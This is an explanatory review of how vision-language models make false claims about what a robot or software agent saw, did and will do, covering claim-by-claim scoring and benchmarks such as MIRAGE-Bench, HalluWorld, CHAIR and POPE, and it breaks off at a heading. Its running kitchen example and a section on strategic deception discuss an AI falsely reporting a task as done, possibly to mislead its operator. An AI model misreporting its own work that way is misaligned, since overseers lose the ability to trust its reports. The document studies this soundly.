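# Object and action hallucination in vision-language models: measuring false claims about what an agent saw, did and will do

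## What a model can claim about a robot's work

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. An embodied agent is a real or simulated robot that perceives a scene and acts in it. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include on-screen avatars and smart glasses. A VLM can describe which objects were present during a robot's work, what the robot did with them, whether the job is finished and what comes next. Any part of that account can be wrong. A hallucination is a claim stated as fact that is unsupported by the model's input or contradicted by independent evidence of what happened.

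Take a kitchen robot that somebody tells to put a mug in the sink. It walks to the counter, picks the mug up and sets it down beside the sink. Then it stops, and a VLM writes this report:

> I see a mug, a sink, a sponge and a kettle. I walked to the counter, picked up the mug, rinsed it and put it in the sink. The task is done. I will return to my dock.

All four objects are there, and the robot did walk to the counter and pick up the mug. But it never rinsed anything, the mug is next to the sink, and the robot's next commands take it to the table. Someone who checked only the nouns would find no errors in this report.

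An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state until the agent stops or somebody stops it. The episode record is the independent evidence of what happened: the object states, the commands, their effects and the final state.

### What the model has to go on

The model that writes the report is often not the model that moved the arm. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a planner for robots that talks with people and works out the steps of a task. The planner then hands the motor work to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction into motor commands, sometimes with written reasoning. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a different arrangement, in which a general-purpose model writes programs that call the robot's functions, reads what they return, and ends the episode with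 a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. Here the same model produces both the commands and the report, but the two may still disagree.

The model receives only a sample of the episode. According to Google's documentation, Gemini models sample video at one frame per second by default, and fast action may lose detail at that rate. In a newer mode, the model selects which stretches of a video to load and how densely. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, gave their VLMs the task instruction and at most 12 evenly spaced frames from one camera. In a two-minute episode, 12 frames would be about eleven seconds apart. A robot could rinse a mug in that time, so the frames may not show whether it did.

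Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, give the model even less information. In their simulated houses, it gets one first-person colour frame per step, the instruction and a history of at most 20 turns. It gets no map, no exact position and no signal that an action worked. They left that signal out because a model that received it could write a correct report just by repeating it.

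Other setups add data from the robot's body. In *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (2025), the VLM receives images in batches of five, along with joint angles and the position of the robot's hand. It describes each batch and then summarises the descriptions. Real robots can carry many more sensors, and Fung and colleagues mention touch, force and audio. A force sensor in the wrist could distinguish an empty gripper from one holding a mug, but the VLM can use the reading only if an engineer includes it in the model's input.

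Sometimes the input also includes a log of the robot's commands. The log is weaker evidence than it looks, because an entry like "place mug in sink: complete" may mean only that the arm finished the motion. Zhao and Yang point out that a status line inferred from the controller can show success even after an object slips. For *GreenWAM* (2026), a robotics model, the developers use a VLM to caption their robot clips. Each clip's label supplies the goal and the target object, but only the frames establish how far the attempt got, so the caption describes a failed motion as an attempt.

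In a proper test, the episode record goes to the verifier and not to the model. The verifier is a program or person that decides from the record whether the task succeeded, without relying on the agent's claims.

### Four kinds of claim

Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination depends on the yardstick. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want anyone who uses the word to state three things:

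- the reference world *W*, which fixes what is true;
- the view *V*, the part of that world that the model could observe;
- the policy *P*, which settles conflicts between sources.

A function *T*(*x*, *c*) then labels each claim *c* in the answer to an input *x* as true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one label is "false". For the mug, *W* is the episode record, *V* is the frames plus the instruction, and *P* could be the rule that the physical state overrides the log. The labelling has to preserve hedges, because "the mug is probably in the sink" is a different claim from "the mug is in the sink".

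The definition of hallucination at the start of this section is a bit broader than Liu and colleagues', because it also covers claims that the input does not support. Suppose the frames stop halfway and the model guesses correctly that the robot put the mug in the sink. Liu and colleagues would label that claim true, but it is still a bad sign for someone deciding whether to trust such reports, because the next guess may be wrong. A claim can also fit the input and be false, as when a poor camera angle makes a mug beside the sink look as if it were in the sink.

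An object claim is a statement that a thing is present or has some visible property. "There is a kettle" is one. A single frame can settle it, provided the kettle is in the picture and nothing hides it. (The negative is harder: one frame without a kettle leaves the rest of the kitchen open.)

A past-action claim is a statement that the agent, or a person on video, did something. One frame is not enough to check it, because the same frame can fit opposite actions, so the evidence has to show change over time in the right order. A still of a gripper around a mug, two centimetres above the counter, fits picking up and putting down equally well. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists dozens of everyday actions whose meaning flips when a clip runs backwards, including opening and closing, inserting and removing, and plugging in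 and unplugging.

Models can miss the direction of an action even when they have the whole clip. *ArrowGEV* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by asking it to locate events, such as opening a door, in reversed videos where the event no longer happens. The model kept selecting the time span where the reversed footage of the event appeared, although a model that tracked direction would have had close to zero overlap with that span.

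The evidence needed to check a claim depends on the action claimed. *MotorMind* (2026), a system for running robots with general VLMs, uses a separate verifier prompt to confirm each step. The prompt gives the model the scene before the step, the current scene and the robot's claim, along with a reminder that it need not agree. This before-and-after pair would show the mug standing in the wrong place, but it would provide little evidence about the rinsing, because a mug looks much the same before and after a quick rinse. Checking that claim requires frames taken during the step or a reading from the tap.

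Rinsing is also what one would expect on the way to a sink. A model can fill gaps left by the frames with a prior, which is an expectation learned from its training data. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) test for this by cutting a meaningful piece of action out of a video, presenting the rest as complete, and checking whether the model describes the missing piece.

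A planned-action claim is a statement of what the agent will do next. No frame captured before the report can confirm "I will now return to my dock", because the evidence is the agent's later behaviour. Checking the claim therefore requires recording after the report. The sentence also doesn't control the robot unless engineers have connected the two. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 papers on language in embodied agents in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*. They warn that readable text does not show that its content matches the environment or that the agent relies on it when acting. One part of the system may write that the robot will return to its dock while another sends it to the table. If the model instead wrote "I have returned to my dock" before the robot had moved, that would be a false past-action claim.

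A completion claim is a statement that the agent has achieved the task. It is false if the final state doesn't meet the goal, so checking it requires knowing both. For example, if a photograph shows a mug beside a sink, we can't tell that the agent failed unless we also know that the instruction was to put the mug *in* the sink.

Those two are usually enough. Lyu and colleagues judge 21 of the 25 simulated tasks in CodeActionBench by the final physical state, and the other four by whether a required event occurs along the way. If the instruction had been to rinse the mug first, the mug task would belong with those four.

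The claim that a task is done can be true even when the claim about the robot's last action is false, though the two are easy to confuse. If a person walks by and drops the mug into the sink, the task is done, but it would be false for the robot to report "I put it in the sink".

Hansen and Xu call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics, and their own figures support this. Gemini Robotics ER 2 picks the right one of five progress brackets, from 0–20% to 80–100%, in 57.4% of cases, where random guessing would get 20%. The model does far better at finding the moment in a video when a critical event happens, scoring 91.3%. An example prompt in *Video understanding*, Google's developer guide for the model, asks for the second at which the task is successfully completed and has the model return an empty value if it never is, an option the mug robot's report needed.

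### Two other meanings of "hallucination" in robotics

Roboticists also use "hallucination" for movements, where no text is involved. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) defines an action hallucination as a motor action that violates physics or the constraints of the environment, such as a path through a solid obstacle or a motion beyond the arm's limits. The paper defines *f*(*s*, *a*) as 1 if action *a*, starting from physical state *s*, respects every constraint, and 0 if it doesn't. The hallucination rate in state *s* is the probability that the policy samples an action with *f* = 0.

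Some action hallucinations provably follow from a common design of vision-language-action models (VLAs). Many VLAs start from random noise and turn it into an action through a continuous function. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or the right, and its policy covers both routes. Some noise values lead left and others lead right. As the noise changes gradually from a left value to a right value, the action changes gradually too, so somewhere in between it points into the island. Such a policy must therefore have a hallucination rate above zero, and more training data won't change that. To avoid this, the policy must either drop one of the routes or make a discrete choice between them before generating the motion.

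Soh and Lim also define a plan hallucination as a sequence of actions that violates a constraint or fails to reach the goal. The mug episode fits this definition because the mug ended up in the wrong place, even though every movement was physically fine. It would still fit if the VLM had reported the mug beside the sink without error. A false planned-action claim is different because the fault is a mismatch between the sentence and the behaviour, whatever the behaviour achieves.

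The other motor-level meaning comes from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*. State hallucination is their name for a VLA that carries on as if it had reached a physical state that it never reached. They count three forms:

- Grasp: the gripper closes on empty air without touching the object. (A grasp that touches the object and slips doesn't count.)
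- Transport: the gripper stays closed and travels towards the destination with nothing in it.
- Place: the gripper opens at the destination without having held the object.

OpenVLA, a widely used open vision-language-action model (VLA), hallucinated in 70% of its attempts on one simulated benchmark. Grasp hallucinations occurred in 70% of attempts, transport hallucinations in 38% and place hallucinations in 16%. A second VLA, π0.5, hallucinated in 40% of its attempts on a different benchmark.

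None of these numbers measures the rate of false reports. OpenVLA completed the task in 26% of attempts, but did so without any state hallucination in only 16%. In the other 10%, it closed its gripper on air at some point but still completed the task, so a report that "the task is done" would have been true. The mug robot, by contrast, held the mug and broke no law of physics, but the report was still false. The two problems can contribute to each other, though. An arm that makes carrying and placing movements with an empty gripper may well leave a log that looks like a success, and a VLM may then write its report from that log.

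### Why a false report need not be a lie

Calling the mug report a lie makes a claim about how it was produced, which the text alone can't support. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses the word only for cases in which a language model knows the true answer but gives a false one because of an instruction or an incentive. A model can hallucinate without knowing the true answer and without any instruction or incentive to give a false one.

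Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, show that a model's output may reveal little about why it is false. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model could say this because it lacks information, because training rewarded agreement with the user, or because it has an objective that the user's false belief would serve. In the kitchen, the same false report about the mug could occur because no frame showed where the mug landed and the model filled in the usual ending, because training rewarded reports of success, or because the system has some objective that goes better if its operator thinks the job is finished.

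Shi and colleagues use "deception" for all three because they define it by its effect on the recipient, so their word shouldn't be read as an accusation either. They reserve "strategic deception" for the last case, and require evidence that the system has an objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output for that reason. One false report about a mug is far from enough. An investigator could look for stronger evidence by changing the incentives to see whether the report changes, reading the model's written reasoning, or checking for a gap between what the model represents internally and what it writes.

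The person who wanted the mug in the sink is misled whatever the cause, but the fix depends on the cause. Better training signals and calibration can help with errors that are side effects of training, while a system that misleads in order to get something needs constraints on its objectives.

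## Recording what happened and scoring a report claim by claim

An evaluator needs to know which claims in a report are false before looking for the cause. Identifying them requires, for each episode, one file with everything the model received and a separate file with what happened.

### Saving the input and building the record

The first file should hold the model's exact input: the frames after any sampling and resizing, the instruction, and any log or earlier turns. Saving only the original video isn't enough, because the software between the camera and the model often discards part of it. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) had six models caption the same 196 short clips and left the frame sampling to each model's provider. The amount of input per second of video varied twelvefold as a result. With a robot, one model might get a frame of the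 mug landing on the counter while another doesn't, and nobody could tell from the saved video which one had been guessing.

The second file is the episode record. For the mug task, it needs the mug's position over time, whether the tap ran, each command with its measured effect, the state of the kitchen when the robot stopped, and where the robot went after the report. The evaluator should define "in the sink" in advance, because otherwise the verdict on a mug balanced on the rim depends on who is judging. A simulator can record nearly all of this automatically. In a real kitchen, somebody has to fit extra cameras and sensors, and the record will still have gaps.

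A log needs separate entries for commands and their effects, since it can show success even when an action failed. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, has a checklist that distinguishes between claiming an action that is missing from the agent's trace and falsely claiming that the task is complete. The distinction is useful, but the first test is too lenient for a robot. If the mug slips out of the gripper on the way to the sink, the trace will still contain a release command at the sink, so the claim "I put it in the sink" will pass.

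Software agents have the same problem. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an office agent that had to message two colleagues about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open Mark's chat, but the click had no effect and Mike's chat stayed open. The agent then sent Mark's information to Mike, as if the chat had switched. Anyone who read only the list of commands would have thought the message had gone to Mark.

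### Splitting the report and labelling each claim

Comparing a report's wording with a correct description doesn't work as a way to score it, though it would be quicker. "I put the mug in the sink" and "I put the mug beside the sink" differ by only one word but describe different outcomes. Khedia and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on captions that human reviewers had accepted or rejected. BLEU-4, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences, had an AUC of 0.510. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted caption outscores a randomly chosen rejected one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

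People also miss things when they judge a text as a whole. The same annotators recorded camera errors, such as a pan described as movement by the subject, in 2.7% of captions when they read a summary of the whole clip and in 12.8% when they read a description of the same clip piece by piece. Part of that gap probably comes from the form, because each piece had its own field for the camera and the summary didn't. But annotators also recorded every other type of error 1.5 to 2.8 times as often when they read piece by piece.

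The evaluator splits the report into single claims. *CREDENCE* (2026), a system for splitting sentences, sets four requirements for the list of claims: each item makes at most one checkable assertion, the list covers the whole sentence, the list keeps every entity, and no two items are near-paraphrases. The instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which concerns question answering from retrieved documents, are to split a conjunction whenever its parts could get different labels. "Rinsed it and put it in the sink" therefore becomes two claims, since a robot can do one without the other.

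Splitting a report into claims can introduce errors. The instructions in *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, give an example in which "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" is split into five facts, including "the doors are paint". A grader would mark that fact false and count the error against the model that wrote the caption, which never said it. Splitting can also lose hedges, and the *EvoTrustRAG* instructions deliberately leave them out. The unified definition of hallucination from Liu and colleagues keeps hedges, but counts a hedged sentence only if it is specific enough to be wrong, as "70% likely" is.

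Each claim then gets one of three labels:

- Supported: the evidence establishes the claim, with the right object, the right relation and the right time.
- Contradicted: the evidence establishes something incompatible with it.
- Undecidable: the evidence does neither.

The third label is needed because records have gaps. *Omni-Captioner* (2025), a study of detailed captioning, acknowledges that a model may describe something that is in the video but missing from the reference description. If the record tracks only the mug and the sink, a correct remark about a spoon won't match anything in it, so absence from the record counts against a claim only where the record is complete for that kind of thing.

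The evaluator should do this labelling twice, first against the episode record to check whether the claim is true, and then against the saved input to check whether the model had any grounds for it. A true claim with no support in the input is a guess. As Liu and colleagues recount, researchers on text summarisation have long counted a statement in a summary as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it, even if the statement is correct.

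Guesses matter because their accuracy depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a model never gets a frame of the end of the task and always writes "the task is done". Over 100 episodes, 90% of its claims are true if the robot succeeds in 90, but only 40% are true if it succeeds in 40, even though the model is the same. Labelling the claims against the model's input would mark all 100 as unsupported in both cases.

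### The mug report, scored

This is how the report from the kitchen comes out against the episode record:

| Kind of claim | Claims in the report | What happened | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | there is a mug; a sink; a sponge; a kettle | All four were there | 0 of 4 |
| Past action | walked to the counter; picked up the mug; rinsed it; put it in the sink | The robot walked and picked up the mug. It rinsed nothing and set the mug down beside the sink | 2 of 4 |
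| Planned action | will return to the dock | The robot went to the table | 1 of 1 |
| Completion | the task is done | The mug was not in the sink | 1 of 1 |
| All claims | | | 4 of 10 |

The pooled rate is 40%, the same as for a report that invented all four objects and got everything else right. A reader who only wants to know whether the mug is in the sink could rely on that second report but would be misled by the first.

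The pooled rate is also easy to change. If the model had named four more objects that were really there, it would have dropped to 4 in 14, or 29%. If the splitter had left the opening sentence as a single claim, it would have risen to 4 in 7, or 57%. *DecMetrics* (2025), which proposes ways to grade the splitting, warns that the same text gets a different score when it is split into a different number of claims. The past-action rate stays at 2 in 4 in both cases, though a model could lower it too by reporting every turn of its wheels.

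Two of the four false claims, "put it in the sink" and "the task is done", come from one physical mistake, which was that the mug landed in the wrong place. Both claims belong in the table, but a count of the robot's mistakes should include that one only once. Tracing false claims back to the step responsible is hard to automate. On the human-labelled runs in *AgentHallu*, a benchmark built for that purpose, the best of 13 models found the right step in 41.1% of cases, and in only 11.6% when the hallucination involved tool use.

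### Denominators, omissions and agreement

If a report makes only one claim about a planned action and that claim is false, the error rate is 100%, which means almost nothing. An evaluator needs many episodes and has to choose a denominator. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for video captions, measures both the share of captions with at least one hallucinated event and the share of events that are hallucinated. The first measure suits a user who would reject a whole report over any error. But it counts a report with one false claim the same as a report with four, so it is little help in working out what went wrong.

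*video-SALMONN 2* (2025) instead divides by the number of events that really happened. The mug robot did three things: it walked to the counter, picked up the mug and set it down beside the sink. Its report misdescribes the last action and adds a rinse, so its hallucination rate for actions would be 2 in 3, or 67%, compared with 50% when dividing by the number of claims made. With this denominator the rate can exceed 100%, because there is no limit on how many events a model can invent. Published hallucination rates are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same denominator.

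Scoring also has to account for claims that can't be decided. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports all three counts for 85,022 claims: 77,293 supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. The hallucination rate is 6.5% of all claims, or 6.7% of those that could be decided, and it would be 9.1% if every unverifiable claim were false. Readers can calculate any of these rates from the three counts. The rates would differ much more for a robot whose record had large gaps.

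None of these rates penalises a model for saying very little. The report "I see a mug" contains no false claims, but it omits all three of the robot's actions. To measure omissions, the evaluator needs to list the events a report ought to mention before reading any reports, then count the missing ones separately. The list should include what the reader needs to know, such as where the mug ended up, but not the kettle, which a report can harmlessly omit.

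Finally, some labels are judgement calls, so at least two people should label a sample of claims independently. Raw agreement flatters them when most claims are true. If two annotators each mark 90% of claims as supported, they will agree 82% of the time by pure chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two annotators agree on 90% of claims and would agree on 82% by chance, κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is not very good.

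Agreement between annotators is meaningful only if they work independently. Khedia and colleagues report a κ of 0.961, but they note that it measures how rarely second reviewers changed the first annotator's work after seeing it, not independent agreement. They handled error bars better, resampling whole clips instead of single captions because captions of the same clip share footage. For a robot, the equivalent is to resample episodes.

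### MIRAGE-Bench: freezing the moment before a mistake

The office agent that wrote to the wrong colleague was hard to study because agents rarely make the same mistake twice in the same place. To test different models at the same point in a task, Zhang and colleagues ran agents based on language models through tasks in six software environments and saved the complete input at steps where something could prompt a hallucination. They kept a step only if the input held enough evidence for a correct decision. Researchers can then give any model the same input and record its next action.

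Some snapshots are edited to imitate a click that does nothing, by replacing the agent's view after the click with its view from before. An evaluator could do the same with a robot by repeating the frame from before a grasp and checking whether the model still reports a mug in the gripper.

They sort hallucinated actions by the part of the input that the action contradicts:

- Task instructions: the agent pursues a goal nobody set or oversteps a constraint.
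- Execution history: the agent repeats a step it has finished or ignores how an earlier one turned out.
- Observations of the environment: the agent clicks a button that isn't there or assumes a state it never reached, as it did with Mark's chat.

The same sorting works for sentences in a report. If the last frame shows the mug beside the sink, "I put it in the sink" contradicts an observation. If the input includes a complete command log with no rinse command, "I rinsed it" contradicts the history.

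A second language model, o4-mini, judges each response. It receives a description of the trap along with the agent's reasoning and action, and scores the response 2 if it is faithful, 1 if it is incomplete and 0 if it is a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that score 0. Among the models with complete results, the rate ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B.

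These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their hallucination rates are out of date. The rates also don't estimate how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work, because every snapshot was chosen as likely to induce hallucination. The variation within a single model is more informative. GPT-4o's pooled rate was 34%, but it hallucinated in 59% of snapshots where the user had requested something impossible, such as sorting by a column that didn't exist, and in none of the snapshots with a distracting pop-up.

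The main weakness is the judge, which matched human annotators' scores on 76% of 160 samples and on 79% of the hallucinated ones. With that much error, the gap between GPT-4o at 33.9% and the open model Qwen2.5-32B at 32.4% is too small to rank them. (Using a model to judge robot video raises further problems, discussed later with the checking of summaries.) A frozen snapshot also leaves out what the agent would have done next, so an agent that looks for missing information gets a 1 whether or not it would later have admitted that it couldn't find any.

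### HalluWorld: worlds in which a program knows every answer

A judge is unnecessary if a program already has a complete record of what is true. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark based on the unified definition of hallucination. It defines the reference world as a set of possible states, a history and a set of rules. In its gridworld, a small game board described in text, the state includes the positions of the agent, the objects and the doors. The history is the list of actions so far, and the rules cover things like fire blocking a path until something wet puts it out. The other two worlds are chess positions and the file system of a Linux computer on which an agent has been working.

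The models answer closed questions, called probes, of five types:

- Perception: reading something off the current view, such as the number of blue balls.
- Memory: keeping track of things across earlier views, such as what changed in a room between two visits.
- Causal: working out what an action or a process leads to, such as which tiles will still be passable after the flood has risen.
- Uncertainty: recognising that the evidence doesn't settle the question, for example about a room the agent has never entered.
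- Compound: combining evidence from several places.

They conclude that frontier models have nearly solved direct perception but still struggle with memory and causal simulation. Here are the error rates for two strong models from the first half of 2026, both with extended reasoning on. Chess has no uncertainty probes because the position is always fully known.

| Model and world | Perception | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound |
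|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, gridworld | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.5, chess | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | – | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Linux | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 23.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, gridworld | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chess | 22.7% | 2.1% | 48.0% | – | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Linux | 9.5% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 39.4% | 9.4% |

The gridworld rows fit the conclusion well, at least for causal questions, but the other rows fit it less well. GPT-5.5 makes almost no causal errors in chess or on Linux, and its weakness on Linux is answering when it should have said the evidence was inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 gets more than a fifth of the chess perception probes wrong, although those probes require working out whether one piece can capture or defend another, which takes much more than seeing where the pieces are.

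Even the gridworld comparison changes the type of question and the format together. Models received the perception levels as lists of objects or character maps, but received all the causal levels in a longer format that includes earlier observations. Liu and colleagues provide a partial check in a separate experiment, in which models answered while moving through the grid. They ran eight causal levels in both the long format and the character map. Models made fewer errors with the long format on five of them, so format is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Format can still have a large effect, since on one level that tests orientation, the error rate was 21.5 percentage points lower with lists than with maps.

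On one causal level, a notice board inside the world correctly stated the rule that governed a gate, but Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, made more errors with the board present (42.0% of probes) than without it (28.4%). Anyone who adds a log to the input of a robot's model should probably test the model with and without it, even if the log is accurate.

One of the Linux cases resembles the mug example. An agent ran a script meant to train a model. The script finished and saved its output files, but it contained no training loop, so no training took place. One probe is whether the saved weights contain updates from the training data. A model answering this probe will get it wrong if it takes the existence of the files as proof of training.

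The models receive all three worlds as text, so to perceive a red ball they only have to find "red ball" in a description that already contains those words. Nothing is blurred, and no event is missed between frames. GPT-5.5's 0.4% is therefore very little evidence of how often a VLM would report a kettle that isn't in a photograph. The causal errors are more relevant to systems with cameras, because the models made them even though the text named every visible object. A sharper camera alone would be unlikely to remove such errors from a robot's report.

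The probes also differ from reports in that the model has to answer every question it is asked, whereas a robot's report contains only what the model includes. A model that would correctly answer "no" to "did you rinse the mug?" might still write in its report that it rinsed the mug.

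## Measuring false claims about objects

Of the two standard measures of object hallucination, one scores a model's free-form text and the other scores its answers to questions. Both use photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object.

### CHAIR: counting false objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the older measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

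CHAIRᵢ = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one false object / all captions

In their example, a photograph shows a woman on the phone, and a captioning model writes that she is sitting on a bench, which isn't in the photograph. The caption mentions three objects (the woman, the phone and the bench), so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ is 1/1. Another model writes that a woman is talking on a cell phone. For the two captions together, CHAIRᵢ is 1/5, or 20%, and CHAIRₛ is 1/2, or 50%. The caption with the bench scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones.

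A program counts the false objects. It maps each object word to one of the 80 categories, so that "player" becomes "person", and looks for that category in the annotators' outlines and in captions that people wrote for the same photograph. It checks both because each leaves out some objects. For example, the annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables. For the models of 2018, the share of captions containing a false object ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% on the main test set.

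CHAIR counts only objects in its vocabulary. COCO has categories for cups and sinks but none for kettles or sponges, so if the model in the kitchen had described a kettle and a sponge that weren't there, its CHAIR score would still have been zero.

CHAIR also favours models that write very little. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five models with two nearly identical requests, one for "a short caption" and one for "a brief description". With the second, the average caption from LLaVA, an early open VLM, grew from 64 words to 91, and the share of its captions with a false object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP, another early VLM, had the best scores on both prompts, at 3.7% and 3.4%, but its captions were only about eight words long. Those scores don't show whether it recognised objects better or just mentioned fewer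 of them.

### POPE: asking whether an object is there

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid these problems. It asks questions like "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs. Each photograph gets three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways to choose the absent ones:

- Random: any categories missing from the photograph.
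- Popular: the most common categories in the whole dataset that are missing from this photograph.
- Adversarial: the missing categories that most often appear alongside the objects present, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop.

The adversarial questions are the hardest because the model's priors favour the wrong answer. InstructBLIP got 88.7% of the random questions right, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones.

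Suppose a model answers 100 such questions, half of them about objects that are present. It says "yes" to 45 of the 50 present objects and to 15 of the 50 absent ones. Its accuracy is 80%. Its precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, is 45/60, or 75%, and its recall, the share of present objects that it confirms, is 45/50, or 90%. POPE's main score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

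Here F1 is about 82%. The model said "yes" 60% of the time, although the right answer was "yes" only 50% of the time.

That gap is a sign of yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows. Some early models answered "yes" to almost every question. MultiModal-GPT did so for every adversarial question, which gave it an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. A model that got 60% of the questions right on both present and absent objects would have an F1 of only 60%, so it would rank below a model that always said "yes". A model that always said "no" would also be 50% accurate, but its F1 would be zero.

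So an F1 score needs the rate of "yes" answers next to it. The bias matters in practice because someone checking on a robot tends to ask questions like "Is the mug in the sink?", to which "yes" is the hoped-for answer. (Some tests of action claims guard against it by pairing each question with one that has the opposite answer.)

POPE's answer key has errors too. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked all 500 photographs. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. In one photograph, annotators had labelled a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The "no" answers were better, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. These problems arose mostly because annotators had missed things that were hard to see, such as people behind glass or chairs behind a tennis player.

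A model that made no mistakes could therefore get an F1 of at most about 94% on the original key, even if every ambiguous question was scored in its favor. The corrections also moved InternVL2.5-26B from first place to tenth among 17 models. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a way for models to decide where in an image to look, checked 234 answers that the original key marked wrong. Under the corrected key, 137 of them were right and 41 were to ambiguous questions, which leaves 56 real errors.

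Unlike label errors, which can make a model look worse than it is, the choice of questions can inflate its score. *THRONE* (2024) notes that POPE's three question sets combined cover at most nine absent categories per photograph. When *THRONE* extended the questions to every COCO category and image, the scores of all 11 models tested dropped sharply.

### Passing the questions and still inventing objects

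A model can answer POPE's questions well and still put false objects in its captions. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 describes a clock on a wall that has none, but correctly answers "no" when asked directly whether there is a clock in the image.

They then measured how common this is. LLaVA-1.5 captioned 500 photographs, and for each false object in a caption they asked the same model whether the object was there. They deleted the object if the model answered "no", which reduced CHAIRₛ from 49.0% to 36.0% and CHAIRᵢ from 14.3% to 9.3%. By my arithmetic, the model answered "no" for about four in ten of its false objects and confirmed the rest.

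The second answer can also be the wrong one. In an example from *VOPE* (2025), a model correctly mentioned books in an image and then denied that there were any.

Li and colleagues had checked POPE against captions in 2023 and found almost perfect agreement. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 and mentioned five. This is compatible with the result from Chen, Yang and colleagues because the two studies asked about different objects. POPE's developers chose the objects to ask about, and a caption would rarely mention most of them. Chen, Yang and colleagues asked only about objects that the model had already invented, which is more useful for checking a finished report.

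Models can improve on one measure without improving on the other. *THRONE*, which scores free-text descriptions, found that some newer models did better on POPE's questions but slightly worse in their descriptions.

### Mentions that are not claims

CHAIR treats every mention of an object as a claim that the object is present. If the kitchen report had included the sentence "There is no cup in the sink", that sentence would have been true and the most useful one in the report, but CHAIR could have counted the cup as a false object if the photograph had no cup in it.

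Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected 25,497 object mentions from the captions of five open models to find out how much this matters. They separate out four kinds of mention that don't assert an object's presence:

- Hedged: "possibly a remote control".
- Negated: "no cars are visible".
- Purpose: "a bench for people to sit on".
- Depictive: "a painting of a ship".

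CHAIR counted about half of these mentions as hallucinations. THRONE, which uses a language model to judge what the text implies, did no better overall. It handled most negations correctly but counted more than half of the hedged and depictive mentions as errors.

Hedged or negated mentions made up about 2% of the objects that CHAIR counted as false for LLaVA-1.5. The share was 28–37% for the four newer models, because they invent fewer objects and hedge or negate more often. A developer could therefore improve a newer model's CHAIR score by training it to hedge less, without removing any false claims.

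The labels have some weaknesses. GPT-4o labeled each mention as a claim or not from the caption alone, and human annotators agreed with its labels on 90.9% of a sample of 250. Hsu and colleagues also dropped about 45% of the candidate mentions because they were compounds like "hot dog" or fitted none of the four kinds. Whether a hedge is a claim is partly a matter of convention. If hedges don't count, a model that put "possibly" before everything would make no false claims but would be useless, so an evaluator should report the share of hedged mentions separately.

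### Marking the exact false words

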